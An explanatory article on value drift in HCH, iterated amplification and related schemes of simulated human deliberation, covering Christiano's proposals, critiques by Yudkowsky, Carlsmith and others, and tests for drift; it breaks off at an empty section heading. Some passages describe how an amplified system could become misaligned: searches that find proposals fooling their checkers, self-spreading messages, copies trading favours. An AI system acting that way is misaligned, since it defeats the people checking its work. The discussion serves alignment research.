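# Value drift in long chains of simulated or amplified human deliberation

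## What are HCH and the other constructions of simulated human deliberation?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Part of the work is stating what people want precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. Several proposals define a person's wishes as whatever that person would conclude after an enormous amount of reflection, and describe the reflection as a computation in which simulated copies of the person think and consult each other. The best known is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2016. It is an unbounded tree of copies of one person who answer each other's questions.

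Researchers disagree about whether such a process would keep the values of the person it starts from. Small errors could pile up over many steps, some patterns of reasoning might reproduce themselves, and a bad argument might persuade one copy after another. Value drift is a change in the values a process expresses that the original person would not count as learning or correction. How prone a construction is to drift depends on its design, especially what each copy sees and passes on.

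### Why define wishes by simulated thinking

Nobody has written down a complete account of what they value. People also form opinions with limited information and time, so an AI that treated their current opinions as final would lock in their mistakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named one way around these problems indirect normativity. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The essay *Indirect decision theory* formalizes the idea by defining the utility U(w) of a possible world w as the rating a person would give w at the end of an idealized process of reflection. A powerful AI should then take the action with the highest expected U.

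The formula relies on the vague phrase "idealized process of reflection", which simulation can make precise. A computer program has a definite output, or distribution of outputs, even if no existing computer could finish running it. If the program simulates a person thinking under good conditions, its output can stand for the person's enlightened judgment, meaning what they would conclude with far more thought, help and information than they actually have.

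Christiano made the first attempt to do this precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, a blog post of 21 April 2012. Someone first makes a mathematical model of one human brain, for instance by taking the simplest model that fits a record of what the person perceived and did. They then specify an environment with immense computing power, in which the modelled person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. U is whatever utility function the person settles on. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a post on a personal blog, compares this with defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition takes one line and nobody can carry out the count, but a mathematician can estimate n very well without it. Similarly, an AI would reason about what the simulated person would probably conclude, without ever needing to run the simulation.

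Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

Critics at the time complained that he had skipped the hard part. *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a LessWrong post that answered him, argues that the proposal formalizes handing the job to a group of human uploads (people running as software) but doesn't explain how to extrapolate a person's values. That critic wanted researchers to work out the human decision procedure from neuroscience, idealize it by its own criteria, and give the result directly to an AI. Defenders see the delegation as the proposal's main merit, since the simulated thinker has centuries to work on the problem and the people building AI may not.

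*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises an objection that is harder to answer. Whoever builds the model must decide what to include, and those decisions are already ethical. Hunger makes people less charitable and less sharp, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity to suffer hunger is part of the basis for empathy, which is a reason to keep it. The designers also have to replace the question of what is right and wrong with "how long do we run the simulation?", and people have no useful intuitions about that. The objection is strongest if the simulated person's views never settle, because the stopping time then determines the answer. If the views do settle, any sufficiently long run gives the same U.

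### The considered-judgment oracle

In Christiano's next construction, described in *Implementing our considered judgment*, the thinker has only a few days for each question rather than centuries. A question Q and its answer A are computer files of at most one gigabyte each. The thinker may do anything they would normally do, such as writing programs, running experiments or talking to a friend. They may also call an oracle, a function J that reads any question and instantly writes an answer.

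Write R[Q J] for the answer that the person gives to Q when they can call J, and R[J] for the whole function that results when Q varies. R[J] should be at least as good as J, because the person can call J as often as they like and then improve on what comes back. Christiano says that J reflects the person's considered judgment when

J = R[J],

that is, when the person, with J to help them, would give exactly the answers that J already gives. More reflection then changes nothing, a condition that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, guarantees that at least one such J exists if J may answer at random, though there may be more than one.

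Chess shows how much a person can do with access to J. To decide whether White can force a win from some position, the person lists White's legal moves and asks J, for each one, whether White wins from the resulting position, with Black to play. If J answers yes for any of them, the person answers yes. If the position is checkmate, the person reads the result off the board. As long as the person takes care with games that loop, every answer is correct by induction, although nobody looks more than one move ahead. Few questions break up as neatly as chess, as Christiano acknowledged, but he thought that being able to examine every intermediate question would help a great deal even with a question like how to get to the moon.

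He also described how a developer might build J from a very strong prediction algorithm. The algorithm keeps a log of questions and answers, and J(Q) is its prediction of the entry that follows Q. In 99 cases out of 100, the machine returns this prediction. In the other case, the person actually spends the few days answering Q, calling J along the way, and the answer goes into the log. If the predictions are perfect, J(Q) equals R[Q J], which is the definition of considered judgment.

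If the developer draws the practice questions at random, nearly all of them will be gibberish, so a predictor could be right 99.999% of the time and still fail on every question that makes sense. Christiano proposed having the predictor also learn which questions the person tends to ask J, and drawing the practice questions from that distribution.

### HCH, weak and strong

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a simpler description of the same recursion. Christiano's original post dates from 29 January 2016, and a copy is on the forum LessWrong (paulfchristiano, 2018, *Humans Consulting HCH*). Suppose a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called HCH, for the time being, "our best way to precisely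 specify 'a human's enlightened judgment'", and added that it had plenty of problems.

Readers of the LessWrong copy asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh passes every question on to the machine, each copy does the same, and the recursion continues forever without any copy doing any work. One commenter, Vaniver, replied that this depends on Hugh's strategy, and gave one that works. Hugh answers any question he can answer himself. When a question is too hard, he splits it into smaller ones, sends those to the machine and combines the replies. For example, he may see that a mathematical conjecture would follow from three lemmas, so he asks for a proof or disproof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma may need further lemmas, and so on until a copy receives a statement simple enough to prove directly. The answers then travel back up. A copy can also report that it made no progress,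 or send along a note of how finely the question has already been divided, in case the questions have become circular.

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, objected that if the questions always shrink, Hugh gets the answer he would have reached without help, only faster. That is hardly a defect in a definition of enlightened judgment, because an unaided Hugh may need thousands of lifetimes to reach that answer.

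Strictly speaking, HCH is a family of constructions because, as Rafael Harth pointed out in the same thread, someone must choose which human to use and how long each copy gets to think, such as an hour or a day. Harth also noted that a literal version would have to pause each person's thinking time while the copies below them worked.

In the version above, now called weak HCH, copies exchange only a question and an answer. In strong HCH, they can exchange many messages, and a message can include a pointer, which is a reference to another copy together with whatever that copy has learned. Suppose one copy has spent its day reading a long legal contract. In weak HCH, it can send up only the summary it thought to write. In strong HCH, a copy elsewhere in the tree that finds the summary unclear can follow a pointer back to the first copy and ask a further question. Strong HCH can therefore use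 far more information than any one copy could read. However, copies also pass on pointers to material they have never examined, which makes it harder for any one of them to vouch for the information moving through the system.

### Versions that a developer could train

Nobody can run HCH, so paulfchristiano defined related constructions that someone could build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P's prediction of HCH itself would generally be better, but a developer cannot check it, because no one can observe what HCH would have said. HCHᴾ involves only real events. A person questions the current predictor and writes an answer, and P learns to predict that answer. HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ follows the same pattern with a prediction market in place of P.

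The version for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns to produce whatever earns a high score, replaces imitation with evaluation. For a learning algorithm A, max-HCHᴬ is the output A produces when it tries to get the best possible evaluation from a human who can consult max-HCHᴬ. The human only has to judge the answer, with help, and need not be able to write it. *Humans consulting HCH*, another copy of the post on the website Arbital, also describes a scheme in which A seeks a high score from HCH itself. Christiano thought that scheme much more likely to lead to good actions, but conventional training methods cannot use it because no one can supply the scores that HCH would give.

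Christiano hoped these systems would be as capable as the algorithm inside them and would stay aligned with the human's enlightened judgment, at least if the human was prudent and wise. He guessed that max-HCHᴬ could probably match the underlying algorithm, but that HCHᴾ and HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ probably could not. He said it was unclear whether the systems would keep reflecting the human's judgment. He also thought that a human who distrusts odd answers and refuses to act on what they cannot follow would keep the system closer to their interests but make it less capable.

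Iterated amplification is the most developed of these schemes. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a training loop with a human expert H and a model X, and the loop alternates between two steps:

1. Amplification. H takes a question Q and thinks of a sub-question that would help. X answers it, H asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds H writes an answer to Q. H and the copies of X together make up a combined system, Amplifyᴴ(X).
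2. Distillation. X trains on the question-and-answer pairs that the combined system produced, until X can give similar answers alone and quickly. The improved X then serves as H's assistant in the next amplification step.

At first X answers at random, so it can't help H and can learn to answer only the questions H can answer alone. Once X can answer simple questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by breaking them into simple ones for X. X then learns to answer the harder questions, and the process repeats. To reduce H's workload, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict how H splits questions and combines answers, and this model does most of that work.

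A small calculation shows the link with HCH. Suppose that the imitation is perfect and that H asks k sub-questions each time. After one round, X answers as one person would. After two rounds, it answers as a person with k helpers would, a team of 1 + k. After n rounds, it answers as a tree of people with n levels would, with 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people in all. HCH is the limit of the scheme as n grows. Real distillation is imperfect, and how its errors behave is a separate question. The trained model also need not contain a tree, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to find shortcuts and to handle whole problems at once.

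They tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links. A hand-written algorithm replaced the human. X learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The experiment supports the claim that the loop can be stable when nobody supplies the right answers. It provides little evidence about people, as the paper acknowledges, and none about value drift, because the hand-written algorithm had no values.

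The scheme has no outside standard of success, which matters a good deal for drift. A good answer is defined only by how H combines sub-answers, and Christiano and colleagues remark that this usually takes value judgments as well as facts. If H combines answers slightly wrongly when given a certain kind of help, the training signal is wrong too, and nothing else in the loop corrects it.

### A chain instead of a tree

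Simulated deliberation can also be sequential. A copy of the person receives a question and a set of notes, spends a day studying, correcting and extending the notes, then hands them to a fresh copy, which does the same. After many days, the last copy writes down a conclusion.

The considered-judgment oracle already allows for this. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano explains how a person with the oracle could learn the result of a very long computation. They advance it by one step, write the new state into a question, and ask the oracle what the computation will give if it continues from there. The copy who receives that question does the same. The only limit is that the state must fit into a gigabyte. If the state is a set of notes on an ethical problem instead of a computer's memory, the process becomes a chain of deliberation in which each copy asks one question and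 passes the answer back unaltered.

A chain is much more like one person thinking for a very long time than a tree is, but the resemblance is partial. Someone who thought for a thousand years would forget things, acquire skills and become a different person. In the chain, every copy starts its day as the same person, and only the notes change from one day to the next. This rules out some ways for values to drift and concentrates the risk in the notes.

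### How much thinking a tree contains

In the comments on the LessWrong copy, a user called cousin_it asked what HCH could do with limited resources, and proposed a definite size: ten levels, ten questions from each person to the level below, and one day of thinking per person. The top level has one person, the next has ten, and the tenth has 10⁹. A tree with b questions per person and d levels has (bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1) people, which here comes to

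1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111.

If each person thinks for a day, the total is 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million years of thought. People on the bottom level, who have nobody to ask, do nine-tenths of it. The person at the top has a single day, like everyone else, and spends it on ten questions and ten replies.

A finding from the bottom level of the tree needs only nine handovers to reach the top. In a chain with the same amount of thinking, a remark in the first copy's notes would need 1,111,111,110 handovers to reach the last copy.

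Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, guessed that the tree could go roughly from "no calculus to general relativity", at least if its members could use pointers. He said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. One of them, cousin_it, objected that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. Every member of the tree starts with the same knowledge and has only one day, so no one in it ever becomes a physicist. To produce general relativity, the tree's expertise would have to come from how more than a billion beginners divide the work. cousin_it asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree. The request is fair, because his guess depends on such days being possible.

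### Three readings of HCH

Disputes about HCH often go wrong because people take it for different kinds of thing. Some read it as a precise account of enlightened judgment, which is otherwise a vague idea. HCH then has to agree with people's firmer intuitions about enlightened judgment, for example that it takes in several points of view and changes only when something new turns up. Others read HCH as a step towards an alignment scheme, an ideal that training methods such as iterated amplification try to approximate. This places it between a pure abstraction and an engineering plan. Coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but gives no procedure for finding out. HCH does give a procedure, and people who read it as a step towards an alignment scheme mostly ask how closely a real system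 can follow it and what trade-offs that involves.

Theorists also treat HCH as a model of computation, like a Turing machine. They replace the human with a well-defined component, such as any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, and ask which problems a tree of these components can solve. This lets them prove theorems, which the other readings don't allow because no one can formally specify a human.

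Value drift matters chiefly when HCH is treated as an account of enlightened judgment or as a step towards an alignment scheme. When HCH is treated as an abstract component in a model of computation, it has no values to lose. If the tree's values drift away from Hugh's, then HCH is a mistaken account of what Hugh would think on reflection. The consequence for the alignment scheme is worse, because a developer could carry out every step of the training perfectly and still produce a system with the wrong values. Researchers working on approximating HCH seldom examine value drift, since they usually assume that HCH is worth approximating.

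## What would count as value drift rather than learning?

People reflect in order to change some of their opinions. If a thousand copies of Hugh worked in turn on a moral question and the last one returned exactly the view Hugh started with, he might see little point in the exercise. A difference between the starting and final views therefore doesn't show that anything went wrong. Value drift covers only changes in values that the original person would not count as learning or correction.

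Most of the difficulty in this definition comes from the phrases "values" and "would not count". A person's decisions depend on both their values and their beliefs, so a new belief can reverse a decision without changing what they care about. "Would not count" refers to a verdict that the original person has not given and may be unable to give.

### Four sources of change

A change in desire is easiest to classify as learning when new facts cause it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says that he would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison, and would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. In both cases the later desire looks like an improvement, and what Loeb cares about has not changed.

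A person can also notice that their views conflict. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a man called Giovanni who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ in any way that matters. These beliefs can't all be true, and Giovanni would give up the third. Most people would call this learning. But he only had to give up at least one of them to be consistent, and someone else could just as consistently give up the second and start donating.

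Sometimes a view changes, or fails to change, because the first framing a person met stayed with them. Someone who reads the case for a position before the case against it may reach a different conclusion from someone who reads them in the opposite order. It is hard to say whether this is a mistake. Carlsmith points out that people form many of their values by accident. For example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, and soon you are living with her in Delaware and reading Seneca. Few people would want to undo every change of this kind.

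The last source is error that nobody defends once they see it, such as a miscopied number, a lost qualification or an invalid inference.

### One question through a short chain

Suppose Hugh wants to know how much weight to give animal suffering. Let w be the number of hours of human suffering that matter as much as one hour of equally intense suffering in a hen. If a friend asks him without warning, Hugh says w is 1/10. He gives fish no weight because he thinks they feel no pain. He then hands the question to a chain of five copies of himself, each of whom works for a day and passes on his notes.

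1. The question reads "How much less does a hen's suffering matter than a person's?" The first copy lists things that people can do and hens can't, mainly reasoning and planning. He writes down 1/10 for hens and 0 for fish.
2. The second copy reads research that convinces him that fish feel pain, and he gives them 1/10 too.
3. The third copy notices that a newborn baby can't reason or plan either, yet he gives a baby's suffering full weight. He decides that these abilities have nothing to do with how much pain matters, and raises w to 1/2.
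4. The fourth copy estimates that a caged hen suffers about half as intensely as a person would in similar confinement. He multiplies 1/2 by 1/2, writes "hens: 1/4" at the top of the notes, and deletes the working.
5. The fifth copy takes 1/4 to be w, and reports it as the answer.

On the second day, a new fact extended Hugh's rule that an animal's pain counts for a tenth to more animals, without changing the rule. The change on the fifth day was an error, because the fourth copy's figure already included a discount for intensity and w should not include one.

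The third day is harder to classify. The copy found a real inconsistency and removed the only reason in the notes for giving hens less weight, so by his reasoning w should have risen to 1. He stopped at 1/2 because the question asked *how much less* a hen's suffering matters, and he assumed that there must be some gap. A chain that started from "Does a hen's suffering matter as much as a person's?" might have reached 1. So the rise from 1/10 to 1/2 is probably learning, and the failure to go further is probably an effect of the question's wording.

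None of this is visible in the final number, which is two and a half times Hugh's first guess of 1/10 and half of what the chain had concluded two days earlier. One more mistake of the right size could have returned the chain to exactly 1/10. Comparing the first and last answers would then have shown no change, even though the chain had learned something and lost it again.

### Idealized advisers

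Hugh's verdict on these steps is hypothetical, and moral philosophers were debating such verdicts long before anyone proposed HCH. Full-information accounts hold, roughly, that what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they fully understood their situation and the ways their life might go. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton all defended versions. In Railton's, what matters is what the informed self would want the actual person to want, rather than what it would want for itself.

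The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who holds such a view should bother to improve the person first. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that information instead serves to give a person an accurate idea of what they are choosing between. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. Without needing to know the favourite in advance, the testers clean the person's palate between flavours, keep them equally hungry and vary the order, so that toothpaste from that morning doesn't spoil the first sample.

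This gives Hugh a reason to treat the research on fish differently from the wording of the question. He learns more about what he is weighing from the research, while the wording works more like the toothpaste. The comparison is limited, because ice cream has a taste he can be right or wrong about, and it is much less clear that a hen's pain has a weight relative to a person's for him to discover.

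Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had earlier argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. On his view, a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can prevent a person from experiencing another as they otherwise would. Someone who grew up in a strict religious community can't go on to experience a secular childhood as a child who never knew anything else would. An adviser who lived through all the options and remembered each would therefore judge the later lives from a perspective shaped by the earlier ones. The most plausible repair is for the adviser to forget each life before living the next, then get all the memories back at the end to compare them. Sobel found this unsatisfactory too. The process might drive the adviser mad, and suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. The adviser's final outlook may also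 be so far from the outlook of each life that they misjudge them all.

A chain of fresh copies carries out the first half of this procedure. Each copy starts with no memory of the days before, so no one goes mad from a thousand years of experience, and one copy's experiences can distort another's judgment only through the notes. But the memories never come back. If the second copy had spent his day in a shed with ten thousand caged hens and come out shaken, the third would only have read a sentence saying so. If a person has to experience some things to judge them, the last copy is in a worse position than Sobel's adviser, who remembers the experiences.

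Copies do better on another of his objections. An adviser's outlook changes over time, so the adviser at one moment may contradict the adviser at the next, and it seems arbitrary to pick one. All the copies of Hugh start from the same moment, so the developer still makes an arbitrary choice, but only once, when deciding whether to copy Hugh at 25 or at 60. Copies also keep ordinary human limits, which, in Sobel's words, "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999).

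Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubted that a person's fully informed adviser would still speak for that person. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, separates two arguments. The first is that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Suppose someone freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathize to understand how much this hurts them, but if she can't empathize herself, she may have no reason to care what the adviser recommends. The second argument is that no such adviser could exist. Only a certain sort of person can appreciate a life of sympathy from the inside, and only a different sort can appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality left on which to base a preference for either life.

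Norlin thinks the second argument shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He also observes that both arguments concern an adviser who knows *everything* about the options. If the adviser knew only what the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. A copy of Hugh fits that description well, since he is Hugh with one more day of study. Much of the objection therefore doesn't apply to individual fresh copies. It may still apply to the conclusion of a long chain, because that conclusion can rest on more than any one copy understood, and Hugh may care about it as little as the blunt woman cares about her adviser's advice.

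In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis replying to Rosati, Beaulieu counts a person's ideals among their motivations. If Hugh wants to be kinder than he is, a conclusion that requires more kindness than he now feels can still be his own.

Carlsmith raises the most fundamental objection. He imagines a machine with "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its program. Its builders could make it far more intelligent and check that the slot hadn't changed, so drift would be simple to define. People have no such slot. Their beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, and reflection is meant to turn the tangle into something coherent, so nobody can hold the values fixed while improving everything else. Carlsmith also considers a rule close to HCH, under which what is valuable for you is whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years,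 provided they took no step that another ten copies would reject after spending a thousand years on that step alone. He asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years or more layers of checking. Wherever the process stops, it seems it could have made a mistake that a longer process would catch.

Starting each copy fresh doesn't answer this objection, because it fixes who is thinking but not how many copies there are, how long they get or what they may pass on. However, Carlsmith limits his objection to processes whose output *defines* what is valuable. It is easier to find a process that one would be glad to defer to because it beats one's present judgment and the available alternatives. The objection is therefore stronger against HCH as a definition of enlightened judgment than against HCH as a step towards an alignment scheme.

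### Four tests of preservation

No one can observe Hugh's values directly, so checking whether a chain has kept them requires indirect tests. Each of the four tests below can pass a chain that has drifted and fail one that hasn't.

The test closest to the definition is to show the original Hugh the whole path and ask whether he endorses the result. This would work well for the five-day chain, because he would spot the mistake with the 1/4 in a minute. He could never read the full record of a million-day chain, and if the chain summarized it for him, it would be choosing the evidence he used to judge it.

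Even a short record can mislead him, because reading it may change him as it changed the copies. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. After reading it, he would say that it had opened his eyes, so his endorsement can't tell us whether it did. As Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap." One safeguard is to ask whether the same method could have persuaded the reader of anything, as a gifted orator might, which would count against it. The novel would still pass this test, because its effect depends on what it says.

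Hugh may also reject a result that he ought to accept. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. This being can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, who would rather have a world of happy puppies. Either could be right about what Carlsmith would value if he understood, and his refusal doesn't settle which one is.

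A different approach is to start several chains from different framings and see whether they agree. This is the ice-cream test with the order of flavours changed. It would have revealed the effect of the wording of Hugh's question, since one chain would have reached 1/2 and another 1. The tester should choose the framings before seeing any results. Disagreement is not always a sign of drift, because two chains can give different answers and both be faithful to Hugh if his values don't determine a single answer.

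Agreement between chains could also reflect either learning or drift. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the blog post that criticized Christiano's 2012 proposal, compares reflection to a climb through hilly country in search of the highest point. It allows that the summit may be so bright that every traveller who stops on a smaller hill sees it and walks on, in which case chains would agree because they had all found the right answer. But Carlsmith suggests that an idea could take over every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it, and still be in some sense wrong. Chains would agree in that case too.

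In the test of harmless rewording, a researcher rephrases one day's notes in the middle of a chain and reruns the rest. If Hugh's fourth copy had written "an hour in a cage counts a quarter as much for a hen as for a person", the fifth would probably have seen that the figure already allowed for intensity, and the answer would have stayed at 1/2. The test is good at finding results that depend on accidents of phrasing, and researchers can apply it to chains of language models as well as to people. They first have to run the chain twice on identical notes to see how much the answers vary by chance. The test won't catch a bad argument that survives paraphrase. It also depends on someone judging that a rewording is harmless, which is hardest in moral questions. "Hens count half as much as people" and "people count twice as much as hens" are arithmetically the same, but a reader might take the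 first as a demand on behalf of hens and the second as an excuse.

A final test is to ask the last reasoner to state the original view and defend it as well as its holder would have. Someone who has learned something can usually explain why they used to think otherwise. The man who wanted to drink the poison can say that he thought it was water. A reasoner who can't reconstruct the old view may have lost it by accident rather than outgrown it. Some real improvements would fail this test, since a person who has come to see that a practice is cruel may no longer be able to make a decent case for it. A clever advocate could also pass it while being mistaken about which view is right.

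This last test has to change when the chain uses fresh copies. The final copy is Hugh as he was on the first morning, so he can easily defend Hugh's original view even if the notes he was given are badly corrupted. The tester should instead check whether the notes still contain the original answer, the reasons for it, and a reply to those reasons. In the five-day chain they don't, because the fourth copy deleted his working. A reader of the last page would learn that hens count for 1/4, but not that anyone had ever said 1/10 or why the third copy gave it up.

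## Does a system made of trustworthy people inherit their values?

Nobody's values changed in Hugh's five-day chain, yet it ended on a figure that no copy had argued for. In a tree of a billion copies, everyone's values might stay the same while the system worked towards something none of them wanted.

In this debate, a person or machine is aligned with someone if it is trying to do what they want. Christiano's scheme requires that a system made of aligned members also be aligned, and critics doubt that it would be.

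### The argument from composition

The best-known version of this doubt comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A person's values affect an outcome only through choices whose consequences that person understands.
2. A system that is far more capable than its members will contain reasoning that none of them understands.
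3. The members' values therefore have no obvious way to influence that reasoning.
4. So a system can have good members and pursue bad ends, unless some further condition holds.

He does not conclude that every such system goes wrong. He wanted Christiano to name the further condition on which the scheme rests.

Yudkowsky's model is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room's replies read like a native speaker's. Searle denied that following such rules amounts to understanding Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, and he applies the same reasoning to values. If the room orders dinner, the man's taste in food has no effect on the order, so a vegetarian could ask for duck without knowing it.

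When Yudkowsky asked what a large system of small agents would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around other people's phone numbers, none of whom understands the whole system. This is close to strong HCH, with phone numbers as the pointers. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fair.

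Yudkowsky's test case was whether a system of copies, each of which starts the day knowing arithmetic and can master algebra by evening, could invent Hessian-free optimization. This method of training neural networks uses information about how the error curves as the network's settings change, without writing out the enormous table of second derivatives (the Hessian) that describes the curvature in full. Everyday metaphors can explain some mathematics, as acceleration explains second derivatives, but he could think of none that would let a person without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design. He suspected that the copies could succeed only by carrying out, step by step, a program that did the thinking for them. Letting them refuse a step would not help much, because they couldn't tell whether the method was being used for a good purpose or a bad one.

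The claim about understanding is too strong, though. In the chess example, each copy understands only his own one-move step, yet the tree answers correctly because a rule links every step to the right overall answer. That rule exists because winning in chess is exactly defined. Nobody has a comparable rule for how much a hen's suffering matters, so the argument still mostly holds for questions about values.

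It also gains support from the fact that very simple sets of operations are often enough to run any program. An entrant in Christiano's contest for criticisms of his approach observed that copies who pass pointers could do this too, by keeping a program's memory behind one pointer and its current position behind another. Limiting how much each copy reads might protect that copy from a corrupting message, but the right input could still make the system as a whole compute anything. The entrant credited another researcher, William Saunders, with the point that copies who see less may also be worse at noticing that this is happening.

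### Where harmful pressure comes from

Christiano wrote his replies into the text of the same post. He agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but said his case had never depended on such a guarantee. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", he wrote, attributing it to specific optimization pressures, where optimization means searching through many possibilities for the ones that score well. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat.

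Suppose a hospital asks a tree of Hughs how to rank patients who are waiting for a kidney. One copy wants a formula that predicts how many years of life each patient would gain. Another tests ten thousand formulas on old records and sends up the most accurate. That formula gives patients lower scores for living in poor districts, because people there have died younger. Every copy worked honestly, yet Hugh would have refused to rank anyone by address. As Christiano's account predicts, the problem arose in the search, which selected formulas only for accuracy.

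Now suppose nobody runs a search. The copy who writes the list of criteria received a question that mentioned only medical benefit, so he leaves out waiting time, which Hugh cares about a great deal. The list departs from Hugh's values even though no pressure pushed the system towards a bad one. Christiano's reply is a good answer to the fear that a system of good people will turn into a hostile agent, but a weaker answer to value drift, which can happen without such pressure.

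A commenter under the post objected that pressure towards misalignment obviously exists, because even ordinary employees put their own interests ahead of their employers'. Christiano answered that he had stated a goal, which was to remove the pressure, and that employees are a hard case because evolution and their own thinking both push them to look after themselves. He listed three ways harmful optimization could still get in:

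- The people in the system may run a search to keep up with competitors and be unable to control what it finds.
- Messages that are good at getting people to pass them on may spread through the system.
- A person may start pursuing harmful ends, either at random or in some unusual situation.

Copies of one careful man are probably less prone than employees to the last of these, but another commenter pointed out that they are not immune. Copies near the top have powerful assistants, and if each wants even a little happiness for himself, they might begin to trade favours.

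Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, says that all the optimization power in HCH should come from the humans, and none from selection among the messages they pass on. Meeting this condition would rule out most of this drift. Hubinger thinks the designers should be able to meet it, since the tree consists entirely of humans and the designers can control what those humans do. He also says that whether HCH is aligned probably depends heavily on which humans the designers pick and what policy those humans follow, and he grants that the humans might carry out a misaligned policy by accident or on purpose.

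His condition is the kind of further premise that Yudkowsky asked for. The designers could try to meet it by telling every copy not to run programs or searches that he doesn't understand. This makes the tree less capable, and if any loss of capability is acceptable, the condition is trivial to satisfy, because a tree whose members refuse everything except simple sums is safe. The condition is interesting only if the tree can meet it and still do difficult work.

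### Can people divide the thinking?

Christiano accepted this framing, writing that if members implement harmful optimization, "we're back to square one". He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can break intellectual work into pieces, which he regarded as an empirical question. In 2018 he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two, but two years later he said progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

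In the comments, a sceptic argued that some problems need at least the equivalent of a year of a competent scientist's general reasoning. If no member has time to follow the reasoning, the members become "human transistors" in a thinking machine that they neither understand nor know how to make safe. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. Together they would have about 1,900 times as much thinking time. The sceptic conceded that they probably could, but doubted that 10 million people with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week, even with nearly 10,000 times as much time in total. In a week, a scientist can absorb what others have found and then add something, which nobody can do in ten minutes.

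The concession narrows the dispute a good deal. Both think that a system whose members have a week each can work without anyone becoming a transistor, so whether a copy can apply his values to his work depends heavily on how long he has to think. But designers have a reason to keep that time short, because they can't collect many examples of a person working for a month.

Christiano's answer about short times was that a group can hold a theory in pieces. If a theory says that two constraints are both true, one person can be responsible for each. He named two kinds of work for which this may fail. The first uses skills that exist only in a person's trained brain and work only on the kind of material they trained on, so a tree would have to learn them from scratch. The second depends on sudden insights that the person can't explain. A tree can replace insight with a search, in which some copies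 propose many solutions and others check them, but a powerful search may turn up a proposal that fools the checkers instead of solving the problem. Christiano hoped that the checkers could check securely because they can use a much larger tree than the proposers. The system's safety therefore depends on whether people can divide the work of checking, which is easier than inventing solutions but may still be hard.

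Another commenter argued that if a problem splits up neatly, the members only have to do their small jobs faithfully, and their own goodness hardly matters. The outcome depends on whether someone chose the right way to split the problem and combine the results. Alignment then becomes a question about the procedure instead of the people, and he thought it was just as hard to solve. A sympathetic reader of Christiano made a similar point but didn't see it as an objection. In this reader's view, the members' alignment ensures that nobody is trying to sabotage the system, and the rest comes from having thought carefully beforehand about how the members should act.

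Ordinary companies offer a rough comparison. One commenter noted that companies do things no employee could do alone and are, in his judgment, only moderately misaligned. He attributed the limited misalignment to executives who understand the overall plan, but Christiano's people with the phone numbers have no such executives.

### A Go player with no score

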